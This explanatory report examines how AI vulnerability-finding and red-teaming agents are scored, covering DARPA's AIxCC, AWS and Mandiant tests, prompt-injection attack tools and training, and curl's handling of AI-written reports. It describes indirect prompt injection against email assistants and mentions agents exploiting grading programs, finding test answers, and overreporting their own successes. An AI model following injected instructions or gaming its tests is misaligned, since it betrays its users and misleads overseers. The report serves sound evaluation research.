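The systems also found flaws that the organizers hadn't planted. DARPA counts 18, with patches for 11, and says that maintainers had discovered and fixed one of the 18 in parallel. Cen Zhang and colleagues count 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12. They don't explain the difference, but they wrote months later, when more of the reports would have gone through disclosure. Either count is evidence that the systems could find unplanted flaws, but neither measures what share they found.

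DARPA's announcement gives an average cost of about $152 per competition task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" means one successful submission, which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on an alert or a set of linked results. The teams spent $359,000 in all, which at $152 each implies about 2,360 successful submissions. But the study's table of submissions, which leaves out duplicates, has only about 430 correct ones. The average therefore probably includes many duplicates, since one system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw.

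The seven teams together spent about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws they found, or about $5,000 per flaw if DARPA's 18 real flaws are included. These averages are high partly because the teams each paid to find many of the same flaws. Team Atlanta spent about $2,400 per flaw it proved. These figures exclude the cost of the two years the teams spent building their systems.

### What has happened since

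These scores come from systems built on models from 2025 or earlier, and newer systems do better on the same flaws. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *FuzzingBrain V2* that their system found 36 of the contest's 40 C flaws, compared with 29 for Team Atlanta's system and 26 for Claude Code. The researchers, some of whom had competed in the final, ran this test themselves. They already knew the flaws, and their system did not have to handle dozens of tasks at once. The improvement is believable but probably smaller in practice than in this test. Lbath and colleagues report that open-weight models can now also find and prove real flaws without human help.

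DARPA then offered the finalists up to $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software. By March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Linux and Android, and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The skills that the contest measured carried over to real software, but the teams first had to adapt their systems, which had been looking for synthetic flaws and writing reports for a scoring program instead of for people.

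### AWS's test of vulnerable and safe code

AWS's Deception Benchmark tests a narrower skill, close to what a refuting agent does. The model reads code and decides whether it is vulnerable or safe. About half the scored samples are vulnerable, and the rest look dangerous but contain something that makes an attack impossible. For example, a page may put a visitor's text into a database query in a way that keeps it from acting as a command. In other safe samples, the code is the same and the protection is in the deployment settings, such as a network rule.

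AWS reports in *The state of AI for security* that it kept only samples that leading models found difficult. Several reviewers then checked each label without seeing one another's verdicts. When they disagreed, AWS stopped scoring the sample instead of correcting its label. It scores 9,695 of the 14,822 samples. A human review of 100 scored samples found no wrong labels, so the error rate is probably below about 3%. Removing disputed samples makes the scores more reliable, but it also excludes the kind of case that experts disagree about in real work.

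AWS tested 12 models with two prompts. It asked for a verdict in the direct prompt and for a proof of exploit in the other, which presumably makes the model explain how an attack would work before labeling the code vulnerable. In the table, a false alarm is safe code that the model labeled vulnerable, and a miss is vulnerable code that it labeled safe.

| Model | False alarms, direct | Misses, direct | False alarms, proof of exploit | Misses, proof of exploit |
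|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.8% | 1.3% | 63.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 44.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.1% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.9% | 32.0% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 0.2% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
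| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 2.2% | 31.8% | 19.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 89.2% | 1.2% | 45.2% | 15.5% |
| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 20.6% |

With the direct prompt, most models labeled almost all the code vulnerable. Mistral Large missed no vulnerabilities, but it also flagged 99% of the safe code, so its perfect recall is little evidence of skill. The second prompt reduced false alarms and increased misses for every model. No model kept both its false-alarm rate and its miss rate below 10%, which AWS considers the minimum requirement for production use.

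### Why balanced samples overstate precision

With the second prompt, GPT-5.4 catches 66.4% of the vulnerable samples and flags 10.1% of the safe ones. When half the samples are vulnerable, its precision is 0.664 / (0.664 + 0.101), or about 87%. If 10 of 1,000 samples were vulnerable, the same rates would produce about 7 true findings and 100 false ones, and precision would be about 6%.

| Model and prompt | Precision if half are vulnerable | If 1 in 10 is | If 1 in 100 is |
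|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, direct | 70% | 20% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5, proof of exploit | 77% | 27% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4, proof of exploit | 87% | 42% | 6% |
| A model with 10% false alarms and 10% misses | 90% | 50% | 8% |

Even a model right at AWS's minimum would bury its users in false findings if one sample in 100 were vulnerable.

The last column is too pessimistic for a scan of ordinary code, because AWS's safe samples are unusually deceptive. A model would raise fewer false alarms on the many lines of a real program that don't look dangerous, so the error rates apply better to places that already look suspicious. In Sheng and colleagues' system, one agent marked 1,034 suspicious places and a second agent kept 96, about 9%. If a similar share of suspicious places are flawed, the "1 in 10" column is the best guide.

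The models also had only one pass and no tools. AWS doubts that more passes would help, because a model that can't tell an effective protection from an ineffective one will repeat its mistake. That may be true of these samples, where the model flagged code even though it had been given the relevant network rule. But in Xiong and Zhang's test on C and C++ code, the same model recognized far more false alarms when it could look things up step by step. AWS's figures are therefore a poor estimate of how a full harness would do. Vendors could measure this themselves, because AWS lets anyone submit a harness's answers for scoring against labels it keeps secret.

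### Mandiant's private test programs

Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, tests its harness on programs it wrote for the purpose. Google Cloud's *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (2026) explains that the programs cover several languages and designs, and that Mandiant's consultants confirm by hand that an attacker could reach and exploit each planted flaw.

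One agent compares the harness's findings with the answer key and accepts only precise matches. A second agent examines findings that aren't in the key and decides whether each is false or a real flaw that nobody planted. A third looks for duplicates. A person then reviews the grading. Mandiant repeats the test for every major release and averages the results, because the harness can give different answers on the same code.

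This careful procedure could measure both precision and recall, but Mandiant hasn't published any scores from it. Mandiant's consultants also supply the rules that determine what the harness looks for. If the same people plant the flaws, the harness may do better on those flaws than on ones they would never think of. Mandiant says it reviews changes to keep the harness from fitting the test programs too closely.

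Mandiant's published figures come from its work for clients. Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* reports that the harness found more than 100 serious flaws in two days while Mandiant was investigating stolen source code. The harness has also led to 12 CVE records. Most of these flaws are probably real, because consultants reproduce each attack, but the figures don't measure recall.

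### Leaked answers and wrong answer keys

A model trained on a description of a flaw may recognize that flaw without being able to find similar ones. The contest, AWS and Mandiant reduce this risk by using new flaws. The risk is higher in tests built on public CVEs, especially when the model was trained after the flaws became public. Agents can also find answers during a test or exploit the grading program. CAISI, the US government's center for evaluating AI models, searched the logs of its own agent tests and found cases of both.

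The answer key can be wrong too. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits programs running on blockchains, disputes some of the serious flaws listed in OpenAI's EVMbench. According to one entry, a user could cancel an order twice and get two refunds. OpenZeppelin says the first cancellation erases the order's owner, so the program rejects the second. If OpenZeppelin is right, an agent that doesn't report this flaw scores lower on recall, while one that does gets credit for a false finding.

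Sometimes a scenario doesn't contain what it is described as containing, so an agent can solve it and earn a point for a skill it never used. *VAST* (Wan, 2026) describes a set of practice systems for red-teaming agents and includes an unusually frank audit of them. Wan inspected 12 of the 88 topics line by line, withdrew seven because the code never ran the mechanism it was supposed to test, and kept the other five only as simplified models. One of the withdrawn topics was meant to involve Kerberos, a network login system, but ran no Kerberos code. The remaining 76 topics got only automated checks, so a full inspection might find more problems.

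### Planted flaws and natural ones

Some of the contest's planted flaws were clearly artificial. A few were backdoors marked with the word "flag," which a developer could fix by deleting them. The size of a code change could also have revealed whether it contained a planted flaw, since changes with one ran from 163 to 1,407 lines and those without one had at least 3,200. There is no evidence that any team used this clue, but an agent could have scored well on those tasks by looking harder at short changes. Other planted flaws may have been unnaturally hard. Two that no system found required an attacker to work through several steps of encryption or encoding.

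Artificial samples can even reverse a ranking of tools. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) compares scanners that search code for passwords and keys by matching patterns. One scanner had the worst precision on artificial samples but raised the fewest false alarms on 292,527 lines of real code, with 0.034 per thousand lines compared with 0.208 for a popular competitor. The artificial samples contained too many of the random-looking strings that confused that scanner and too few of the example passwords common in real documentation. The test covered only four projects and no AI agents, but an agent's score could depend on the mix of samples in the same way.

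Scores on ordinary code also don't carry over to code written to mislead a reviewer, as Kaikai Zhang, Zihan Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*.

### Vendors that rank themselves first

A vendor that runs its own comparison chooses the samples, the settings and the measure of success. DeepSource's *Benchmarks* ranks DeepSource's code reviewer above seven competitors on 165 samples from public CVEs, 82 of them vulnerable and 83 fixed. DeepSource reports that its product found 60 of the vulnerable samples (73%) with 100% precision, while Cursor Bugbot found 88% with 74% precision.

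DeepSource ranks the tools by F1, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). Its own tool scores 84.5% and Bugbot scores 80.5%. F1 is a reasonable choice because a tool can't get a high score by flagging everything or almost nothing. But a customer who cares most about missing as little as possible would prefer Bugbot.

The 100% also covers only one kind of false alarm. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, counted a false positive only when a tool reported the original flaw in code that no longer had it, so a tool could give 15 false warnings about other problems and still score 100%. Even for the original flaws, no false positives in 83 samples is consistent with a false-alarm rate of about 3.6%. At that rate, precision would fall to about 17% if one sample in 100 were vulnerable.

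DeepSource hid the tools' names from the judge and published every verdict, so outsiders can recheck the scoring. But DeepSource chose the samples, and two of the flaws it presents as its best catches have been public since 2017 and 2019.

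## Agents that test AI products: when one weakness is counted many times

Red-teaming agents also attack AI products, such as chatbots and other agents. For example, they might test whether a stranger could get a company's email assistant to forward private messages. One way is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the assistant follows them when it reads the text. These tests usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that made the product do something it shouldn't. This rate may count the same weakness thousands of times, and the repeats are hard to identify because a chatbot's weakness rarely has a location. In DARPA's contest, each planted flaw had a known place in the code, so the organizers could tell when two teams had found the same one.

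### The tools and their owners

Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares 16 tools, using facts from their repositories, documentation and announcements as of November 9. Promptfoo, now part of OpenAI, tests AI applications and agents and can run automatically whenever developers change them. NVIDIA's garak scans a model for several kinds of weakness, and Microsoft's PyRIT lets security teams script attacks that take several messages. All three are open source, so outsiders can check what counts as a success in each. Dreadnode sells a commercial platform. On November 3, the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode, but the deal had not closed by November 9.

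These tools can easily produce many attacks. Dreadnode advertises more than 70 attack strategies and 600 "transforms," presumably ways of altering an attack. If every strategy worked with every transform, a single goal could produce 42,000 attacks. Lasso Security, another vendor, describes an engine that generates variations of one harmful request. This is a sensible way to test whether a product recognizes a disguised request, but the number of variations is a poor guide to how many weaknesses the test could find.

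### What a success rate depends on

The same contest can produce very different success rates. Gray Swan, which ran a red-teaming challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute, divided the number of successful attacks by the number of chats. That rate was only 1.47% for the most robust model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but attackers got every model to misbehave in every way the contest tested. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, describes results from Gray Swan's platform both as a 100% success rate and as one violation every 25 chats, or 4%. Both can be true if the first figure counts targets that failed at least once and the second counts chats.

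The number of tries matters for the same reason. If each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1.47% per try, that chance is about 52% for 50 tries and 98% for 250. Real tries aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures and some targets may resist every attempt, but a success rate is still hard to interpret without the number of tries.

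In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a model that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection. Attacks written in advance succeeded about 0.5% of the time, while an attacker that could revise its attack up to 248 times succeeded in 30% of cases. Part of the difference comes from the choice of cases. The first figure covers 420 cases, and the second covers 40 that the *PIPETTE* team selected because simple attacks on another model had already succeeded in them.

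Other testing choices can change which product looks safest. Conley and Chang (2026) found in *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, that models ranked in a different order under single-message attacks than under multi-message attacks. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *PIArena* that defenses against prompt injection are hard to compare reliably because the field has no shared test platform.

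A success rate also depends on who or what decides that an attack succeeded. TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model in AI security* (2026) reports a study in which Lasso ran 1,000 attacks on simulated applications and let the attacking agents grade themselves. The agents claimed 303 successes, of which 155 were false, and missed 30 real ones. Their claims had a precision of 49% and a recall of 83%. Michael Sromin, an engineer at Lasso, said that relying on the agents' own grades would have given a success rate of about 42% when the true rate was 25%. Those percentages fit the counts only if the comparison covers a little over 700 attacks, and TechTalks doesn't explain what happened to the rest. Sromin recommends planting a secret and checking for an exact match, as XBOW does.

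Even an independent judge needs a rule for what counts as a successful attack. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used three sets of tests. In one, AgentHazard, a language model scores the harm from 0 to 10, and an attack counts only if it scores at least 7 and is marked harmful. A lower threshold could raise the success rate even if the product behaved the same way. In the other two, ordinary code checks whether the attack had the intended effect, for instance on the records in a simulated business system.

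The harness a target model runs in can matter as much as the model. Mao and colleagues ran the same published attacks on 98 cases from one of those sets. Attacks on MiniMax-M2.7 succeeded 53% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code and 16% of the time in OpenAI's Codex. For Kimi-K2.6 the order was reversed, with 37% succeeding in Claude Code and 58% in Codex. A customer can't use either model's rate in one harness to predict its rate in the other.

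The test setup can also make agents appear safer than they are. When the target agents in those cases had their usual built-in tools, they tended not to use the simulated business systems at all. The judge checked only those systems, so it recorded the attacks as failed, as if the agents had refused. Mao and colleagues removed the built-in tools to prevent this.

Lasso's study varied the attacker's harness instead. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports that an attacker built on Kimi-K2.6 succeeded about 1% of the time with Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and about 24% with an open-source harness called deepagents. The SDK needed extra software to communicate with another company's model, and TechTalks reports that this cut the average attack from 14.3 turns to one. The 1% therefore reflects a compatibility problem in the attacker, but a customer who saw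 only that figure might think the applications were safe.

Lasso, which reported this result, sells automated red-teaming, so it benefits if customers think they need to test more combinations. The explanation is plausible, though, and the study also includes less dramatic results. Claude Sonnet 5 did about equally well in both harnesses, as did the five models on average.

### One weakness or twenty

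Suppose an assistant has 25 weaknesses and two agents each attack it 2,000 times. Agent A finds one weakness and exploits it with 1,000 different wordings. Agent B succeeds 20 times, but each success exposes a different weakness.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,000 | 20 |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 1% |
| Weaknesses found | 1 | 20 |
| Recall | 4% | 80% |
| Weaknesses left if the owner repairs all those found | 24 | 5 |

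Agent A's success rate is 50 times Agent B's, but Agent B is much more useful to the owner. The rate is misleading after the repairs too. If the owner reruns Agent A's 1,000 attacks and they all fail, the company can truthfully say that the success rate fell from 50% to zero, even though 24 of the 25 weaknesses remain.

Repeated findings of the same weakness shouldn't count as separate discoveries, but they are useful. They show that the weakness is easy to exploit, and they can reveal a repair that blocks some wordings but not others.

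Weaknesses are harder to count in AI products than in ordinary software such as the Linux kernel. In ordinary software, the main test of whether two flaws are separate is whether a programmer could fix one without fixing the other. That test doesn't always give a clear answer for an AI product, because the fix may be more training, which can change many behaviors at once.

Mao and colleagues show how much the count of weaknesses can depend on how they are grouped. Their system produced 117 explanations of why attacks worked, which they sorted into eight families. The most common family appeared in 15 of the 18 combinations of test set, model and harness. The boundaries between families are blurry, because explanations were only slightly more similar within a family (0.28 on average, where 1 means identical) than across families (0.22).

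They also wrote one repair for each family and reran that family's attacks on AgentHazard. The success rate fell by 36 percentage points on average across the seven families found there. This is some evidence that attacks in a family share a cause, since one change stopped many of them. But about a third of attacks still succeeded with all the repairs applied together, so a family may well contain more than one weakness.

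Several vendors could also each report the same weakness as a new one in their own products. CAISI found families of attacks that often worked in several scenarios and on several models, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions.

### When more attacks produced a weaker defense

Developers often train a model on the attacks that succeeded against it, so repeats of the same attack can affect the product as well as the count of weaknesses. Zorz, citing the PIPETTE paper in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (November 2026), reported that agents trained on a larger set of attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests.

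He and colleagues ran each of two existing attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both tools learn by trial and error. The researchers used 560 practice cases and kept every attack that worked. With Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the cases and RL-Hammer on 33%.

They then used each collection to train the models in two ways. In supervised training, the model learned to copy what it had done when no attack was present. In reinforcement learning, it received a reward for finishing the user's task without following the attacker's instructions. He and colleagues tested the models on 40 new cases with three kinds of attack that had not appeared in training. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack succeeded most often. It also includes PIPETTE, their own tool, which receives extra reward when an attack succeeds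 in a new way.

| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B:** successful attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Attack success after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Attack success after supervised training | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B:** successful attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Attack success after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
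| Attack success after supervised training | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks gave a weaker defense than training on RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons, but only one difference is large. With Qwen3-4B and reinforcement learning, attackers hijacked the model trained on PISmith's collection in 19 of the 40 cases, compared with 11 for the model trained on RL-Hammer's. The other three comparisons differ by one or two cases. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two collections were nearly the same size, so those results provide little evidence about the effect of having more attacks. "Easier to hijack" here means easier than a model trained on the smaller collection, not easier than an untrained one.

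PIPETTE's collections of attacks were the largest but produced the lowest success rates in all four tests, so having more attacks does not by itself make a defense worse. Variety seems to matter more than number, although the tools also differed in how they sampled attacks.

To look for repeats, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, then grouped the descriptions into recurring strategies. Another model rated how well those strategies explained a set of attacks from other sources, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a tool keeps finding new strategies, this score should rise as its collection grows. With Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.2, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.6. PISmith's stopped rising or fell after the first 50 of 250 training steps.

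This suggests that the two older tools mostly reworded attacks they had already found, but it doesn't show how many of the 7,132 attacks were repeats. Nobody has checked the second model's ratings against human ratings, and He and colleagues don't claim that a lack of variety fully explains the weaker defense. PIPETTE earned rewards based on the same kind of rating, so its high score is less surprising, and the hijacking tests are better evidence for the tool.

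Attacks can also have a low success rate because the product has stopped working. After supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-3.1-8B finished only 15% of ordinary tasks with no attack present, down from 40%. An agent that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so testers also need to report how often the product completes ordinary tasks.

### Removing the critic

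*Agent Hacks Agents* directly compares success during a search with success on new cases. In its system, one agent proposes why an attack should work and what evidence would disprove that explanation. Others design the attack and compare the result with the explanation. Every ten rounds, a critic reviews the record for weak explanations, gaps in coverage and attacks that only exploit the scoring. The critic's comments guide later rounds, but it doesn't reject individual findings as Cloudflare's refuting agent does.

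Mao and colleagues ran the system with and without the critic. During discovery, it could learn from each attempt. It then had one attempt at each held-out case, meaning a case kept out of the search, and could no longer learn from the results. The figures they emphasize come from MiniMax-M2.7 running in Claude Code on AgentHazard:

| | With the critic | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Success during discovery | 74.00% | 72.46% |
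| Success on 90 held-out cases | 75.56% | 57.78% |
| Explanations that led to a success on held-out cases | 10 | 7 |

Removing the critic made almost no difference during discovery, but it lowered the success rate on the held-out cases by 17.78 percentage points, or 16 successful attacks out of 90. A system can keep succeeding during discovery with a few ideas that suit those particular cases, so its success rate in that phase is a poor guide to what it would find elsewhere. To show that its agent finds general weaknesses, a vendor should report results on cases the agent has never seen, with a fixed number of tries.

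The 17.78-point fall was the largest among the 18 combinations. Removing the critic lowered success by an average of 5.8 points, with falls of about 12 points on AgentHazard and less than 4 on each of the other two test sets. In three combinations, success rose without the critic. Removing the check that compares each result with the proposed explanation lowered success on held-out cases in all 18 combinations, by an average of 13.4 points.

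## curl and the public vulnerability records: what the receivers saw

Open-source maintainers have to read the vulnerability reports that agents help write, and Daniel Stenberg has published one of the fullest accounts of doing so. Stenberg leads development of curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, which he estimates has thirty billion installations. In 2025, curl's maintainers confirmed fewer than 5% of the security reports they received. By spring 2026, they were getting twice as many reports and confirming about 15% of them. Public vulnerability records also grew sharply in 2026, but they rarely show which tool found a flaw, so it is much harder to tell how much of that growth is due to agents.

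### The end of curl's bug bounty

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated in July that about 20% of the year's reports were "AI slop," his term for junk reports written by a model. About 5% of all reports described real vulnerabilities. He suspected that AI had also written some of the remaining three quarters, which were not obviously slop, but he couldn't tell. The 5% figure therefore doesn't show how often AI-written reports were right.

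Three or four people each spent at least half an hour on every report. One report in 20 described a genuine vulnerability, so they spent at least a combined 28 hours on the other 19. Stenberg found HackerOne's reputation penalty a weak deterrent because people can open a new account.

curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. According to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), the bounty had brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019, and in earlier years more than 15% of reports had been genuine. He suspects that the money attracted bad reports. That can't be the whole explanation, because HackerOne's figures showed no similar rise at other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails. The 5% is therefore a poor guide to what other projects were receiving in 2025.

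### Better reports, and more of them

curl returned to HackerOne in March 2026 after a short period on GitHub, and *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a change in the reports from then on. daily.dev's summary of that post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*, says that 15 to 16% of reports were confirmed and that the volume had doubled. These figures imply at least six times as many real vulnerabilities per month as in 2025.

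Ending the bounty may have deterred careless senders, which would raise the share of reports that were real but not the number of real ones. Better models and wider use of them are therefore a more likely reason for most of the increase. People from other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and git, reported the same trend in a Mastodon poll. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. The bounty brought in 87 over almost seven years.

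Good reports also take a lot of work to handle. Stenberg reports in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that curl was receiving more than one a day in May. For each real vulnerability, the team has to write a patch, work out when the mistake entered the code and publish an advisory. In July the project accepted no vulnerability reports, so that its maintainers could recover. Stenberg writes in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026) that this may have been the project's best decision in a long while.

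Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more people can help assess and fix them. This gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws, which Stenberg considers unfortunate but unavoidable. He says that slop has practically disappeared and that AI played some part in every recent report. The main complaints now are that reports are far too long and that models are bad at distinguishing vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports described ordinary bugs.

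### Anonymous senders and named systems

The share of reports that curl confirms depends on who sends them as well as on which tools they use. In December 2025, when curl was still confirming less than 5% of reports overall, people had used AI tools to find all three vulnerabilities it was about to announce. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* mentions them alongside two new pieces of AI slop.

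An average can hide the results of a few skilled users. Suppose a careful team sends 10 reports, 4 of them real, and careless people send 90, 1 of them real. The confirmed share is 5%, even if everyone used the same model. If 70 of the careless reports stop coming, the share rises to about 14% without any improvement in the model.

Results from a named system are more informative about that system, provided its maker reports everything it flagged. curl has had several:

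| Source of the findings | Findings | What curl's maintainers decided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 claimed vulnerabilities | 1 vulnerability, 1 ordinary bug, 3 false |
| An engineer from Trail of Bits working with OpenAI, June 2026 | 22 issues | 1 vulnerability confirmed by June 12 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 claimed vulnerabilities | 5 vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, 4 neither |
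| The security company AISLE, over about a year | Total not given | 35 vulnerabilities |

Only the Mythos Preview and OSS Scanner rows can be used to calculate precision. The engineer's 22 issues, which Stenberg (2026) mentions in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, were of varying severity, and the team may not have finished assessing them. AISLE has found more curl vulnerabilities with CVE numbers than any other group or person, but Stenberg doesn't say how many of its reports were wrong. Skilled people at AISLE also check its findings, so the result isn't the work of its software alone.

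### What Anthropic's models found in curl

Stenberg never got direct access to Mythos Preview. Someone else ran it on about 178,000 lines of curl's code and, on May 6, sent him results that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the maintainers agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated its severity low. Three of the others were limitations that curl's documentation already describes.

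This is much worse than the 90.6% that outside firms reported for Anthropic's wider scan. If nine in ten of the model's findings in curl were real, a result of one or fewer out of five would occur by chance only about once in 2,000 scans. The 90.6% therefore doesn't apply to curl, but the firms weren't necessarily wrong. Their figure covered findings that the model had rated high or critical, and curl's maintainers may have applied a stricter definition of a vulnerability.

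The scan probably also missed many vulnerabilities. By June 12 curl had 18 waiting to be announced, and only one of the model's claims had been correct. Most of the other 17 were presumably already in the code when the model scanned it five weeks earlier.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it was much better than earlier tools. His comparison is somewhat unfair, as he partly acknowledges, because AISLE, ZeroPath and Codex Security had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, so the easiest problems were gone. The model also reported about 20 ordinary bugs, with barely any false positives.

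Anthropic later found a much more serious flaw in curl. On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's OSS Scanner, a service for open-source projects, to report that a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. curl kept using a piece of memory after releasing it, and the server could fill that memory with its own data. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. They rated its severity high, the first such rating since 2023, but not critical, because an attack would most likely just crash the program. The May scan had reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities, so if this flaw was already in the code, the scan missed it.

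curl joined the OSS Scanner program in late October and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email on November 5. The maintainers confirmed five (11%), all of low severity. But another 36 were ordinary bugs, so 41 of the 45 findings (91%) identified something that needed fixing. The scanner's precision is therefore 11% or 91%, depending on whether the question is about vulnerabilities or bugs of any kind. One of the four remaining findings was so wrong that its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

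By comparison, if about 15% of curl's ordinary reports in 2026 were vulnerabilities and 43% were other bugs, 58% identified a real problem. The scanner was evidently better than the average sender at finding bugs, but worse at judging which ones affected security. Part of the gap in confirmed vulnerabilities may exist because the curl project had recently begun to reject more reports of the least likely attacks.

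Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe programming language would most likely have prevented 14 of the 81 curl vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026, or about 17%. AddressSanitizer, the automatic check that Carlini and colleagues use to separate real memory errors from invented ones, is therefore unlikely to settle most of curl's cases.

### What Linux kernel maintainers say

Kernel maintainers have said they are overwhelmed by AI-assisted bug hunting, but recent complaints are mainly about volume. In an online discussion, the commenter usef- cites the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman alongside Stenberg to argue that recent reports are no longer slop. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the poll.

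Linux kernel developers now ask people to treat a bug found with a language model as public, according to Lbath and colleagues. If others are likely to find the same bug, secrecy may delay the repair without keeping the flaw from attackers. curl's new policy also makes more reports public, but based on the flaw's severity rather than how it was found.

### A wider study of agents' abilities

Lbath and colleagues, who work at NIST, Université Grenoble Alpes and the University of Maryland, looked for evidence beyond individual projects. They collected 53,057 sources, including papers, company reports, news articles and maintainers' accounts. Two agents marked 9,859 of these as relevant, and other agents closely read 1,100 that seemed especially important. A script found that 99.6% of the quotations the agents used as evidence matched their sources word for word. This check rules out invented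 quotations but not quotations the agents misunderstood.

The study rates how much of a task a system can do without a person:

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Advise a person who does the work |
| 2 | Carry out steps that a person specifies |
| 3 | Plan and run the whole task, with a person preparing the target or helping when it gets stuck |
| 4 | Complete the task on a given target without help |
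| 5 | Also choose its own targets and work on many of them over long periods |

A separate scale rates correctness. A system gets credit for a level only if most of its results hold up. It counts as expert if its results hold up as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time when nobody has published a rate for experts. The top category is for expert results on code that people and fuzzers have examined for years. Having a person check the results afterward doesn't lower a system's level, so reports from a level 4 system may still need checking before they go to a maintainer.

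Two authors reviewed the software's ratings and confirmed 90% of its autonomy levels. Where it had also rated correctness, they confirmed both ratings in 82 of 94 cases (87%). They agreed with each other on the level 88% of the time, about as often as they agreed with the software. Their agreement with the software may be too high because they were reviewing its ratings. They had agreed with it much less often when they scored cases themselves.

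### Leaving out the builders' own claims

When Lbath and colleagues tested their conclusions without the builders' own reports (E1 evidence), the date for unattended discovery and proof moved only from June to August 2025. The June date is based on XBOW's HackerOne record, and the August date on a system for Android apps that confirmed 97% of the new vulnerabilities it reported.

This makes the date more credible, but the test doesn't exclude all of builders' claims about their own systems, because E2 evidence can come from a builder if it includes details that others can check. The earliest E3 result the study lists for unattended discovery is from April 2026, when Chrome confirmed vulnerabilities reported by an agent running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Independent confirmation may have come sooner, because the study lists only the first result to reach each rating.

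Claims that agents can check their own patches depend more on evidence from the builders. Without E1 evidence, the date for agents doing these checks unattended moves from October 2025 to September 2026. Even the later date relies on the rollback rate OpenAI reports for its Defense Factory, which doesn't show whether a fix removed the whole vulnerability.

### Which reports lead to fixes

Lbath and colleagues compare how often reports lead to a fix, grouping programs by how they reach the software's owner:

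| Program | Reports | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Part of the owner's own workflow** | | | |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| **Curated reports to outside maintainers** | | | |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| **Bulk reports to outside maintainers** | | | |
| syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
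| Anthropic, after outside review | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

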